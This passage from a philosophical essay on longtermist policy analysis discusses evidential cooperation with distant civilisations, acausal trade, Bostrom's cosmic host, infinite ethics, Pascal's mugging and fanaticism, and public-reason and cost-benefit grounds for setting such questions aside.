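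If only a quarter of the agents value B and the rest value A, the compromise gives A 2N units, compared with 2.25N when all agents serve their own values. Both sides could still gain if agents who value A compromised only half the time and those who value B always did. A would then get 2.375N, and B would get 1.25N instead of 0.75N.

Many such bargains are possible, and the agents have to settle on the same one without talking. Treutlein suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. But it is unclear what "without an agreement" means for agents who never negotiate. He also finds that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and making a smaller one. In one of his models, halving your belief that others hold the other value cuts the gains from compromise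 to roughly a quarter.

### Objections to the premises

The argument's main premises are a noncausal decision theory, a very large universe, enough correlation with agents who have other values, and some knowledge of those values.

Critics often object that evidential reasoning seems to recommend avoiding harmless acts that are only symptoms of something bad. Suppose a gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, although gum helps to prevent abscesses. An evidential reasoner might refuse gum because chewing it would be evidence that she has the gene. Oesterheld replies that some noncausal theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with copies of oneself, since sharing a cause with an outcome is different from running the same reasoning as another agent. He adds that the gene presumably works through cravings, so a person who decides by thinking about the statistics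 may learn little about her genes from her choice.

He also argues that causal decision theorists who are unsure of their theory should give evidential cooperation some weight. He cites an argument by Treutlein that in a large enough universe the noncausal theories would then dominate the calculation. Causal decision theorists would then be acting on a theory they think is probably false, which many people would regard as a reason to reject the method.

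The size of the universe is the least controversial premise. A spatially infinite universe is a popular model among cosmologists, and several other theories in physics imply a vast number of civilisations. Oesterheld thinks that even someone who gives a probability of one half to the universe being that large should act mostly as if it is, because her choices would matter far more if it were. He notes that this doesn't hold for all values, since a person who wants to raise average welfare, for instance, has more influence if the universe is small. An infinite universe also makes it hard to say that cooperation increases the total of anything.

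The most serious dispute is about correlation. Oesterheld expects our decisions to correlate with those of agents who want very different things, because people can use the same decision theory whatever their goals. Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, accepts evidential cooperation in theory but argues that such correlations are fragile. They require agents to share a decision theory, form beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, and even a change of mood might break the correlation. He asks whether Alice's decisions after lunch are more likely to correlate with her own before lunch or with those of a random alien who accepts the same theory. If they are more likely to correlate with her own, he argues, then the agents who correlate with us mostly share our origins and therefore our values, which leaves little to trade.

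Buhler wrote this in 2023 and published it later, warning that it may not reflect his current views. He considers a post by Anthony DiGiovanni a better statement of the same case. DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) proposes a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values.

In the example with A and B, this would reverse the recommendation if the two groups were equally large and you were more than twice as correlated with your own group as with the other. But the groups may differ in size. A would lose a million units if a million near-copies all compromised along with you, and would gain two billion if a trillion strangers who value B each became 0.1 percentage points more likely to compromise. Buhler's lunch question compares one agent with another, so we can't use it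 to work out which total is larger, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

We also need some idea of what these civilisations value. Oesterheld hopes to learn about this from evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures evolve. He thinks rough guesses will do if the values of evolved beings lie close together, since a slightly wrong guess about one civilisation's values will still help another. If values form small, isolated clusters, a slightly wrong guess may help nobody. Buhler thinks it is practically impossible to predict the values of the particular agents who correlate with us. He recommends carrying on as before, because someone who guesses is more likely to sacrifice her own goals for nothing than to gain from trade.

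This objection is strongest against detailed plans, but much of what Oesterheld recommends is fairly generic, such as promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also favours avoiding futures that nearly every value system would reject, such as ones full of war and premature death. Campaigning for one's own contested values becomes less attractive, because doing so is evidence that others are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

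His most distinctive proposal is to ensure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory, so that they can work out the compromise themselves. He prefers this in several respects to giving an AI the values of distant civilisations directly. If the argument turned out to be wrong, giving an AI those values would be much worse than giving it our own. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that hosts his paper, says in its *Overview* of the subject that evidential cooperation is not currently one of its research priorities.

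### Bargains between superintelligences

Acausal trade is a related idea that doesn't require the parties to be similar. Each party has a detailed model of the other, perhaps including its source code, and cooperates only if the model shows that the other will cooperate too. Humans can't model distant minds this well, so people usually discuss acausal trade only in relation to superintelligent AI systems, as Oesterheld notes.

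Two parties who try to predict each other risk going round in circles, because each has to predict the other's prediction of it, and so on. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems on the subject, argues that they can avoid this by using proofs instead of simulations. Let x be the claim that both parties cooperate, and suppose each has a policy of cooperating if it can prove that a proof of x would lead to x.

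Suppose each party will cooperate if it can prove the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true", where x is the claim that both parties cooperate. If x is provable, so is this weaker conditional, which means both parties cooperate and x is true. This reasoning itself proves the conditional, so both parties cooperate. The argument takes six lines of formal logic and involves no endless regress, but it assumes that each party knows the other's policy, which is a great deal to know about a civilisation one has never observed.

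Critch also thinks that bargains between two civilisations are less important than norms that many of them could accept. A civilisation would do better to ask what most others would want than to make something for one particular partner, and it could have some say in what the norms are. He expects many of the norms to be about respecting boundaries, for example that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He doubts that any norm would require a species to give up its survival, because most species want to exist and wouldn't agree to it.

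If Critch is right, the practical consequences are modest. The norms would give us further reason to be honest, peaceful and considerate, which most people already think we should be. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically, so AI safety would remain as important as before. However, he leaves most of the argument for the special status of boundaries for later, and someone raised with human norms might easily overestimate how natural they would seem to everyone else.

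### The cosmic host

Aliens could affect a policy analysis even if every noncausal decision theory is wrong. If humanity died out, other civilisations might settle the galaxies that our descendants would have reached. If they settled nine-tenths of those galaxies and used them as well as we would have, preventing our extinction would be worth about a tenth of the usual longtermist estimate, which is a small correction to a figure like 10¹⁶ lives. The analysis would change more if the wishes of other civilisations had some authority over us.

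Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that they may. By the cosmic host he means the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several independent ways one could exist. If we live in a simulation, someone is running it. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, it almost certainly contains far more advanced civilisations, though he doubts there are any in the part we can observe. Some theories in physics imply many universes, and some religions posit a god or gods. We might also create a member of the host by building superintelligence.

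Members of the host could develop common norms in several ways. Advanced societies might come to want similar things as they mature. Those in contact could establish rules much as human societies do, and those out of contact could model one another and adjust their behaviour accordingly. Even enemies might agree on some rules, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

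A host that can't reach us could still influence us if it controls places we care about and acts there according to how it predicts we will behave here. That would give us a prudential reason to respect its norms, provided we can guess what they are. Bostrom thinks we may have moral reasons too. He compares us to a passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open. The passenger should respect their wishes even if he is strong enough to close it. Another reason to respect the host's norms is that beings who surpass us in almost every field of knowledge may also know more about morality.

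Bostrom therefore recommends humility. Any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates widely, respects the host's norms and doesn't insist on getting its own way. He adds that we shouldn't decide for ourselves how much say our civilisation deserves, for instance by assuming that each civilisation gets one vote. He also remarks that "game theory may be morally suspect", warning that even reaching the right decision in a calculating way could count against us.

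A 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong points out that much of this rests on a series of unstated assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. Other civilisations would have to be rational in some sense we recognise, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens far beyond their borders. Their preferences would also have to be binding on us and discoverable by a superintelligence.

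The critique gives reasons to doubt several of them. Messages between stars take so long that negotiation may be impractical. A rule that a stronger party can impose with almost no effort amounts to domination rather than a norm. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, lose interest in expansion or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If those in the host are a small minority of all advanced civilisations, it is unclear why their preferences should bind anyone.

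Its author has also begun testing whether instructions can make current language models give more weight to a cosmic host. In early results, model families differed in their leanings but tended to remain centred on human interests despite the instructions. Little can be inferred about superintelligence from these results, but they do not support the hope that AI systems will adopt cosmic norms on their own.

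### Speed or quality

Even people who accept that a host exists disagree about what it would want us to do. Bostrom suggests that it may want us to build superintelligence, which would be better than we are at working out the host's norms and acting on them. He thinks it is very unclear how the timing would affect the superintelligence's character. His main conclusion about timing is that, other things being equal, the host would probably dislike delays that make us much more likely never to build one.

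In one of Bostrom's examples, a developer with a year's lead stops for six months to check its safety measures. This pause is limited because competitors will eventually catch up. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a six-month global moratorium. This is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the enforcing agencies may grow in the meantime. Bostrom also worries that extinction or permanent stagnation could prevent superintelligence during a long delay.

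The forum critic who called for quality before speed in response to Bostrom's 2026 timing paper also sees "weird accelerationist vibes" in the 2024 paper. He compares launching a system that is 80 or 95 per cent likely to be out of control to taking an antisocial child to a birthday party when you could have taught the child to behave first. He argues that if we can't align AI with human values, we should at least make it good at building peaceful coalitions. He adds that this matters even on a person-affecting view, since other civilisations exist whatever we decide.

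Part of the disagreement is about whether delaying superintelligence could mean that humanity never builds it. The critic thinks this is unlikely, because humanity would probably rebuild after a catastrophe and a totalitarian regime without superintelligence would eventually collapse, though he isn't confident of either point. Bostrom fears that new technology, such as automated censorship and lie detection, could make stagnation permanent. But he also accepts that a quarrelsome superintelligence may be worse for the host than none, and that the host may prefer us to solve alignment first if this doesn't greatly raise the risk of never building one. Both men could therefore support a six-month safety pause by the leading developer. They are more likely to disagree about a global pause, which the critic considers difficult but feasible.

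## Infinite value and very small probabilities

Evidential cooperation looks worthwhile because a very large universe would contain so many civilisations to cooperate with. But if the universe is infinite, it is hard to explain how any act could make the world better, even one that has nothing to do with aliens. Suppose infinitely many people live happy lives. Total welfare is then infinite, and it is still infinite after you save a child from drowning, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total does not change it.

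In "Infinite Ethics", Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis. If we rank acts by the total value of the world that results, rescuing the child is no better than letting her drown, and preventing a genocide is no better than committing one. Bostrom thinks that people who add up welfare must either solve the problem or give up their theory. Infinite lifespans raise a similar problem in his timing models. Tiny chances of vast value, which are often discussed alongside infinite value, cause problems even when everything is finite.

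### Counting only the difference

Carlsmith considers paralysis the easier problem. If you want to help people, you can judge an act by how much welfare it adds instead of by the resulting total. Saving the child adds the welfare in the rest of her life. Bostrom objects that this approach abandons the aim of improving the world as a whole and doesn't help with acts that have infinite effects. Carlsmith is content to help people without changing the world's total. He agrees that infinite effects are a serious problem, but nobody had a good way to compare them in the first place.

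In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) discuss a rule for comparing outcomes whose total welfare is infinite. The rule subtracts each person's welfare in the second outcome from their welfare in the first, then adds up the differences. For example, person 1 might have a welfare of 0 in the first outcome and everyone else 1, while in the second outcome persons 2 and 3 have 0 and everyone else has 1. The differences are −1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros forever. They add up to 1, so the first outcome is better even though both totals are infinite. The rule applies only when the sum is the same in whatever order we add the differences.

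A similar rule for risky choices lets an analyst ignore everyone whose chances are the same whichever option we choose. That probably includes nearly everyone in an infinite universe, because our effects cannot travel faster than light and life as we know it will end when the universe runs down. Random fluctuations might go on producing conscious brains after that, and our acts might affect which ones appear. But we have no idea how, so the probabilities do not vary with what we do.

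Tarsney and Wilkinson cannot rule out some stranger possibilities. Our descendants might create new universes, or build computers that perform infinitely many calculations in a finite time. If so, making humanity's survival more likely would also make infinitely many future lives more likely. Under a noncausal decision theory, our choices might also be evidence about what infinitely many copies of us do. Some infinite effects are easy to judge, though others are much harder. For example, raising the chance of an infinite, happy population from 50 to 51 per cent without making anything else worse is clearly an improvement.

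### Pareto against impartiality

The deeper conflict involves no uncertainty. Worlds A and B contain the same infinite list of people. Every second person has a welfare of 1 in A, but only every fourth person does in B. Everyone else in each world has a welfare of 0.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
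| **World B** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

World A is better for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody. According to the Pareto principle, A is therefore the better world.

Impartiality, however, seems to imply that A and B are equally good, which contradicts the Pareto principle. If it doesn't matter which people are happy, two worlds should be equally good whenever we can pair off their people so that both members of each pair have the same welfare and nobody is left over. We can pair person 3 in A with person 5 in B, person 5 with person 9, person 7 with person 13, and so on through all the happy people. The people at 0 can also be paired one to one.

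With only eight people, the pairing would fail, because four are happy in A and only two in B. It works in an infinite world because neither list runs out.

Carlsmith would keep the Pareto principle and give up full impartiality, partly because he finds one implication of full impartiality horrible. In a world where infinitely many people suffer, each with a welfare of −1, we could add infinitely many more people at −1 and still pair the enlarged population one-to-one with the original. Full impartiality therefore implies that adding them does no harm.

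The Pareto principle is compatible with a weaker kind of impartiality, under which swapping the welfare levels of any finite number of people makes the world neither better nor worse. But full impartiality is hard to abandon. Suppose that in world C, none of the people from A or B exist and every second person is happy. C looks exactly as good as A. We can also pair its people with those of B, so it is hard to see what would make C better than B. Yet A is better than B, so C cannot be equal in value to both.

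### Repairs and their costs

The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan propose a solution that uses people's positions in space and time. We choose a point, draw a region around it that grows evenly in all directions, and compare the welfare inside the region in each world. One world is better if, whichever point we choose, its welfare eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. If the people in A and B stand in a line in numerical order, A comes out better, as it should.

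The drawback is that distance starts to matter for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines an infinite row of utopian planets with no contact between them. If we moved them all an inch closer together, nobody living on them would notice, but any large enough region would contain more utopias than before, and the surplus would grow without limit as the region grew. On this view, the move would be worth making even if it came with a million new planets full of misery.

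Counting by time or place can also give a different answer from counting by person. Suppose infinitely many immortal people all start out happy, and each day one more becomes sad forever. On any day, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are sad. But each person is happy for a limited time and then sad forever. Carlsmith would rather live in the reverse world, where everyone starts out sad and one more person becomes permanently happy each day, even though almost everyone there is sad on any day.

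To compare regions, we must also match places in one world with places in the other. Wilkinson (2021) thinks this is no obstacle in practice. All the futures we can choose between share the same past, so we can identify each future point by its distance from past events. Carlsmith doubts this works for new universes that our descendants might create, since these may have no such relation to our past.

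A more drastic solution is to give some people less weight than others, to make an infinite sum finite. Suppose the first place in a list counts fully, the second counts half, the third a quarter, and so on. A single happy person, at +1, in second place is then worth 1/2. If we moved her to first place and put a suffering person, at −1, in the fourth place and every place after it, the total would be 1 − 1/4, or 3/4. The change would count as an improvement, even though it creates infinitely many suffering people to move one happy person up one place. Discounting future welfare works in much the same way, and the sum can still be infinite if infinitely many people are alive at the same time.

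Bostrom explored a third repair, which replaces ordinary infinity with hyperreal numbers. These include infinite numbers of different sizes, so adding one happy life to an infinite total makes it larger. But the results depend on the order in which we count people, and on an arbitrary mathematical choice about which infinite sets of positions are "large". If people's welfare levels alternate between 2 and −2 forever, the running total alternates between 2 and 0. The world's value is 2 if the odd positions form a large set and 0 if the even positions do, and there is no ethical reason to prefer either choice. Bostrom concludes that the available repairs work only partly and have severe side effects.

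We could instead accept that some worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. World C might be incomparable with both A and B. Some incomparability may be unavoidable. Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a proof that any ranking that respects both the Pareto principle and the weaker kind of impartiality must either leave some pairs of worlds unranked or be impossible to write down as an explicit rule.

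Accepting incomparability leaves an analyst without guidance in cases where we might want it most. Suppose we can raise the chance that an infinite population comes to exist from 50 to 51 per cent, and that this population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. The added good and bad have no definite sum, because the total depends on the order in which we add them. If many real choices are like this, the analyst may be unable to recommend anything.

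Incomparability in rare cases still seems the least bad of these drawbacks. Philosophers already disagree about whether every pair of finite outcomes can be ranked, whereas few people would be willing to pay to move happy planets closer together.

### Pascal's wager

The oldest argument from infinite value is religious. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that it is reasonable to wager on God's existence because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so even a very small chance of that reward is worth more than anything finite a believer might give up.

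For an analyst who accepted this reasoning, malaria and extinction would matter only through their effects on how likely people are to reach heaven. Carlsmith mentions converting people alive today to the most probable religion with an infinite afterlife as an alternative to the usual longtermist projects. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that whether afterlives support longtermism depends on whether they take place in time and come after the present.

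Carlsmith questions whether even a confident atheist can assign Catholicism a probability of zero, given how many people believe it. A common reply is that the infinite stakes cancel out, because for every god who rewards belief there could be one who punishes it. Carlsmith doubts that they cancel exactly. A religion with a long history and many followers deserves more credence than one that a philosopher has just invented to balance it, and even the slightest imbalance would stop the stakes from cancelling.

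A stronger objection is that the wager's arithmetic doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of pursuing an infinite reward. A one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven has the same infinite expected value as a guarantee of it. If there is also even a tiny chance of an infinitely bad hell, the expected value is undefined.

One could avoid this by maximising the probability of an infinitely good outcome minus the probability of an infinitely bad one, and Bostrom considered a rule close to this. But Carlsmith shows that a simple version of the rule gives one barely conscious lizard that stays slightly happy forever the same value as infinitely many people living in perfect bliss. If each of those people once gets a speck of dust in their eye, their world contains infinite pain as well as infinite pleasure. Under the simple version, these cancel, so their world is worth no more than an empty one.

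### Small chances of finite prizes

Pascal's mugging is a version of the wager with finite stakes. A stranger asks you for £10 and promises that, if you pay, he will use powers from outside our world to save 10³⁰ people. You are almost sure he is lying, but you give him a one in 10²⁰ chance of telling the truth. The expected benefit of paying is then 10¹⁰ lives, which is more than the population of the Earth. If you assign a lower probability, he can offset it by promising to save more people.

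You might answer that bigger promises are less believable. This works only if your confidence falls at least as fast as the promised number rises, however large it gets. If he promises to save 10³⁰ people, you would have to put the chance that he is telling the truth at no more than about one in 10³⁰ for the expected benefit to be no more than one life.

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough value outweighs any certain but modest good. It is hard to dismiss because the alternatives have problems too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2024) show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or intransitive. Suppose you can either save a million people for certain or have a 99 per cent chance of saving ten million. Each further option multiplies the number of people by ten and the probability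 by 0.99.

| Steps from the sure thing | Probability of success | People saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 10⁶ |
| 1 | 99 per cent | 10⁷ |
| 100 | about 37 per cent | 10¹⁰⁶ |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁶ |
| 2,000 | about 1 in 540 million | 10²⁰⁰⁶ |

Each step looks like an improvement, since ten times as many people would live and the chance of success hardly changes. If every step is an improvement, and improvements add up, then the last option is better than the first. It would then be right to let a million people die for a 1 in 540 million chance of saving a much larger number. With more steps, the chance could be as small as you like, and a theory that implies you should still take it is reckless.

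A timid theory avoids this because, under it, not every step is an improvement. Somewhere in the sequence, a prize ten times larger doesn't make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The same happens if each step multiplies the prize by a billion, so such a theory sometimes lets us give up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

Under an intransitive theory, each step is an improvement, but the last option is not better than the first. Someone who followed the theory might pay a small fee for each of the 2,000 steps, then pay again to return to the first option.

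Francis gives everyday examples in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper. It would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow. Most of us avoid both mistakes, but we have no general theory that avoids them without giving up transitivity.

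Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory which is reckless about finite prizes and ranks an infinite prize above every finite one will also rank any chance of the infinite prize, however small, above any finite good. This infinite form of recklessness is worse because losses and probabilities stop mattering. Someone pursuing an infinite prize does not have to reconsider, as someone gambling on a finite prize would, if the odds turn out to be a trillion times worse than she thought or if the gamble will kill a million people.

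### Accepting fanaticism or ignoring small chances

Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that rejecting it has worse implications. One is that the right choice can depend on distant events that we cannot affect. Suppose a timid theory gives a world in which n billion happy people ever live a value of n/(n + 10), so that no world's value can reach 1. You can create 10 billion happy lives for certain, or take a 40 per cent chance of creating 100 billion. On this theory, the certain option is better if fewer than 10 billion happy people have already lived, and the gamble is better if more have. A new estimate of the population of ancient Egypt could therefore change what you ought to do for people in the future.

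In another of Wilkinson's arguments, you don't know how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. On some theories that reject fanaticism, you should choose the sure thing now, even though you know you would prefer the gamble whatever archaeologists discovered about the valley.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither this argument nor a similar one by Beckstead and Thomas persuasive. The principles behind the two arguments conflict with fanaticism in their general form, though narrower versions of these principles can support it.

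A coin game illustrates the kind of trouble fanaticism causes. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and you save 2 people if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility contributes one life to the expected number saved, so that number is infinite, although the number you actually save will be finite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore value the game above any of its possible results, and would give up even a trillion lives saved for the chance to play again.

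The main practical alternative to fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This lets us dismiss the mugger's claim, and it matches how people behave, since nobody plans for every conceivable accident. It might also let us dismiss the possibility of computers that perform infinitely many calculations.

However, small risks add up. Suppose we ignore any probability below one in a million, and not wearing a seat belt adds one in five million to your chance of dying on each car journey. You would never have a reason to wear one, but over 50,000 journeys the extra risk would be about 1 per cent. The voter in Bostrom's 2014 example, whose chance of deciding the election was one in five million, would have no reason to vote. If we apply the threshold to a lifetime of journeys or to a whole campaign instead, the advice changes, so the theory needs a principled way to choose between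 these groupings. Any exact threshold also seems arbitrary, because a tiny change in probability would make a decisive consideration irrelevant.

Neither approach is attractive, but for an actual policy, ignoring minute chances is more acceptable than paying the mugger. This judgement rests on which mistakes are more dangerous, and it doesn't answer Wilkinson's argument.

### What already affects longtermism

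The two problems need separate solutions. Worlds A and B conflict with our principles even though no probabilities are involved, and the mugger's offer involves nothing infinite. A probability threshold would not help with an infinite universe, because many cosmologists think the universe is fairly likely to be infinite. Counting only the difference an act makes would not resolve the mugger's case, because he promises to make an enormous difference.

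Fanaticism matters even for mundane longtermism, which can depend on small changes in the probability of a vast future. In Bostrom's 2013 example, an act reduces existential risk by one in 100 million. If we ignore probabilities below one in a million, the act's expected value falls from 10⁸ lives to zero. The journalist Dylan Matthews accused longtermists in 2015 of falling for Pascal's mugging, and settling questions about simulations or aliens would not answer that charge.

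Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend strong longtermism, consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They suspect that avoiding fanaticism would require giving up too much, but they also suggest that the probabilities may not be small enough to be a problem, especially when society as a whole is deciding. Carlsmith finds the second answer unsatisfying, because altruists often have to decide as individuals and nobody has a principled account of which probabilities are too small.

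For a government, the second answer is stronger than he allows. A programme that lowered this century's risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would have a one in a thousand chance of preventing it. Governments routinely deal with chances of that size in ordinary safety policy. Even counting only people alive today, the programme would save about eight million lives in expectation. The charge of fanaticism is stronger against a donor whose gift changes the risk by one in ten billion, if she considers her gift on its own.

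Infinite ethics is less of a threat to most mundane analysis. As long as our acts predictably affect only a finite part of the universe, an analyst can count the differences there and ignore everything else. But longtermists want to influence whether humanity survives, and choices that do so are the most likely to affect whether someone eventually creates infinitely many lives. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that these effects either strengthen the case for longtermism, because infinite stakes in the far future outweigh everything else, or make many of our options incomparable. They think widespread incomparability would be a good reason to reject the theory of value on which their version of the case rests. They hope the correct extension of this theory to infinite worlds will avoid that result, but admit that nobody has identified that extension yet.

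Infinite value could also change what longtermists want from the future. If every extra happy life counts equally, a one in ten million chance of settling a billion galaxies is worth a hundred galaxies in expectation, so it beats a guarantee of one galaxy. Carlsmith suggests that someone hoping for infinite value might prefer the guarantee. She may care most that a wise and reasonably well-resourced civilisation exists, since it could work out which infinite projects are possible and worthwhile. He notes that this goal also looks good when only finite value is considered, and that this agreement is perhaps suspicious.

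## Reasons for setting arcane questions aside

A government can't wait for philosophers to solve infinite ethics before it decides how many vaccines to stockpile. But a deadline only justifies postponing arcane questions, and there are four arguments for setting them aside more fully. First, hard problems may be easier to solve in parts. Second, laws that bind everyone should perhaps rest on reasons that everyone can share. Third, familiar reasons may be enough to justify an action. Fourth, arcane reasons may not clearly favour any option.

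### Solving a problem in parts

Bostrom's three reasons for leaving arcane questions out of his timing paper amount to an argument for dividing the labour. They are that the whole question is too complex to answer at once, that the simple points would be harder to see if the arcane ones came first, and that what we learn about one part will still be useful when we add the others.

The last premise holds only if the parts don't interact much. In the worked case from his timing model, the best delay is 9.4 years. Suppose we live in a simulation that its owners might end, with a 2 per cent risk each year. If this risk is the same before and after the launch of superintelligence, the best delay rises only to about 10.7 years. If the risk begins with the launch, perhaps because a superintelligence would use too much computing power, the best delay is about 26 years.

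An analyst could add the constant risk at the end as a small correction, but if the risk begins with the launch, a date calculated without it would be badly wrong. Someone who has never considered the simulation argument can't tell which case she is in, so even when the labour is divided, she still needs to look briefly at whatever she leaves out.

Bostrom could reply that both new figures come from his mundane model, and that without it nobody could say how much a risk of shutdown matters. This reply is good if somebody eventually does the remaining work and readers treat the first result as conditional, which many of Bostrom's readers did not. It works less well for infinite ethics, because if expected lifespans are infinite, there is no total to correct.

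### Reasons that citizens can share

A law applies even to people who reject the philosophy behind it. Defenders of public reason conclude that the state should justify its laws with reasons that citizens can share despite their different religions and philosophies. Hardly any view about simulations or noncausal decision theory is widely shared, so on this account no such view can justify a law.

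The philosopher John Rawls gave guidelines for this kind of public inquiry in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that citizens and officials should rely on general common-sense beliefs and reasoning, and on the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial. They should not appeal to religious or philosophical doctrines about the whole truth, or even to elaborate economic theories that are in dispute.

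These guidelines resemble Bostrom's test for the mundane, but they exclude more, because an idea can be familiar and still controversial. The impersonal view is mundane in Bostrom's sense, yet many people deny that it would be a great loss if future generations never existed. An analyst who leaves out simulations because citizens disagree about them should therefore be just as careful about relying on the impersonal view. Rawls meant his guidelines only for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, but a decision that could kill everyone arguably falls under basic justice.

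Courts and regulators have drawn similar lines, but based on evidence rather than on how many people agree. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected all of Pfizer's claims against a European ban on the use of one of its antibiotics in animal feed (UNEP 2002). Under the court's rule, quoted in the legal commentary *Precautionary Principle*, authorities may act without conclusive scientific evidence of whether a risk is real or how serious it is. But they can't base a preventive measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and must first assess how likely and how serious the harm would be.

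American law went back and forth on the same problem. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects, but courts have long excused them from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences. In 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality added a rule that an agency unable to obtain important information had to describe the worst case and say how likely it was.

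The council withdrew the worst-case rule in 1986. The new rule required agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, including improbable catastrophes, as long as the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not pure conjecture. In 1989, in a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court accepted the change, noting the concern that the old rule overemphasised highly speculative harms. The council repealed its regulations in 2025, but the statute has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects since 2023.

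A risk can sound strange and still qualify under both the European rule and the American rule of 1986. An engineered pandemic deadlier than any in history could qualify, since biologists can study how pathogens spread and kill. The danger that simulators will switch us off would not qualify under either rule, because nobody has scientific data about it. Some arcane questions fall in between. For example, a court could accept an anthropic correction to the record of asteroid impacts if statisticians agreed on how to make it.

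One objection to relying on shared beliefs is that they can lag behind the evidence, as they did with superintelligence. Rawls's standard partly answers this because it covers truths that are available to citizens as well as those they already accept. Published evidence that anyone can check therefore qualifies before most people have checked it. Public reason also limits what a state may impose but not what it may investigate, so a government could fund research on a disputed risk without basing a law on it. These replies help most where new evidence is likely to appear. Evidence may never settle disputes about infinite ethics, so citizens could go on rejecting a correct view indefinitely.

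### When familiar reasons are enough

If ordinary reasons already justify an action, and arcane ones would not reverse that conclusion, an analyst can recommend it without resolving the arcane questions. Shulman and Thornley use a similar argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to show that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending far more to prevent disasters. They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies have had to apply to major regulations since the Reagan administration.

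They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Together, these give about a 17 per cent chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

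Shulman and Thornley list measures that could lower the risk of global catastrophe, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect the programme to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

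| Assumptions | Value of the benefits | Benefits divided by a cost of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 0.1 points; $7 million a life; 7 per cent discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points; $11.8 million a life; 3 per cent discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1, but they offer little support for either number. They defend the lower one mainly by imagining a vast set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

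On their most cautious assumptions, the programme is worth its cost if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. That is a small share of a 1.85 per cent risk, but if the true risk were only 0.1 per cent a decade, the programme would have to remove over 60 per cent of it.

The measures against pandemics have firmer support, because the case for them doesn't require an estimate of the chance of an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

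Cost-benefit analysis doesn't justify everything that longtermists might want. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a slightly lower risk of extinction. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose inhabitants trained to restart civilisation. It might also cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would lose the support of most of its citizens. They want longtermists to commit, in politics, to a policy based on cost-benefit analysis and on what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments.

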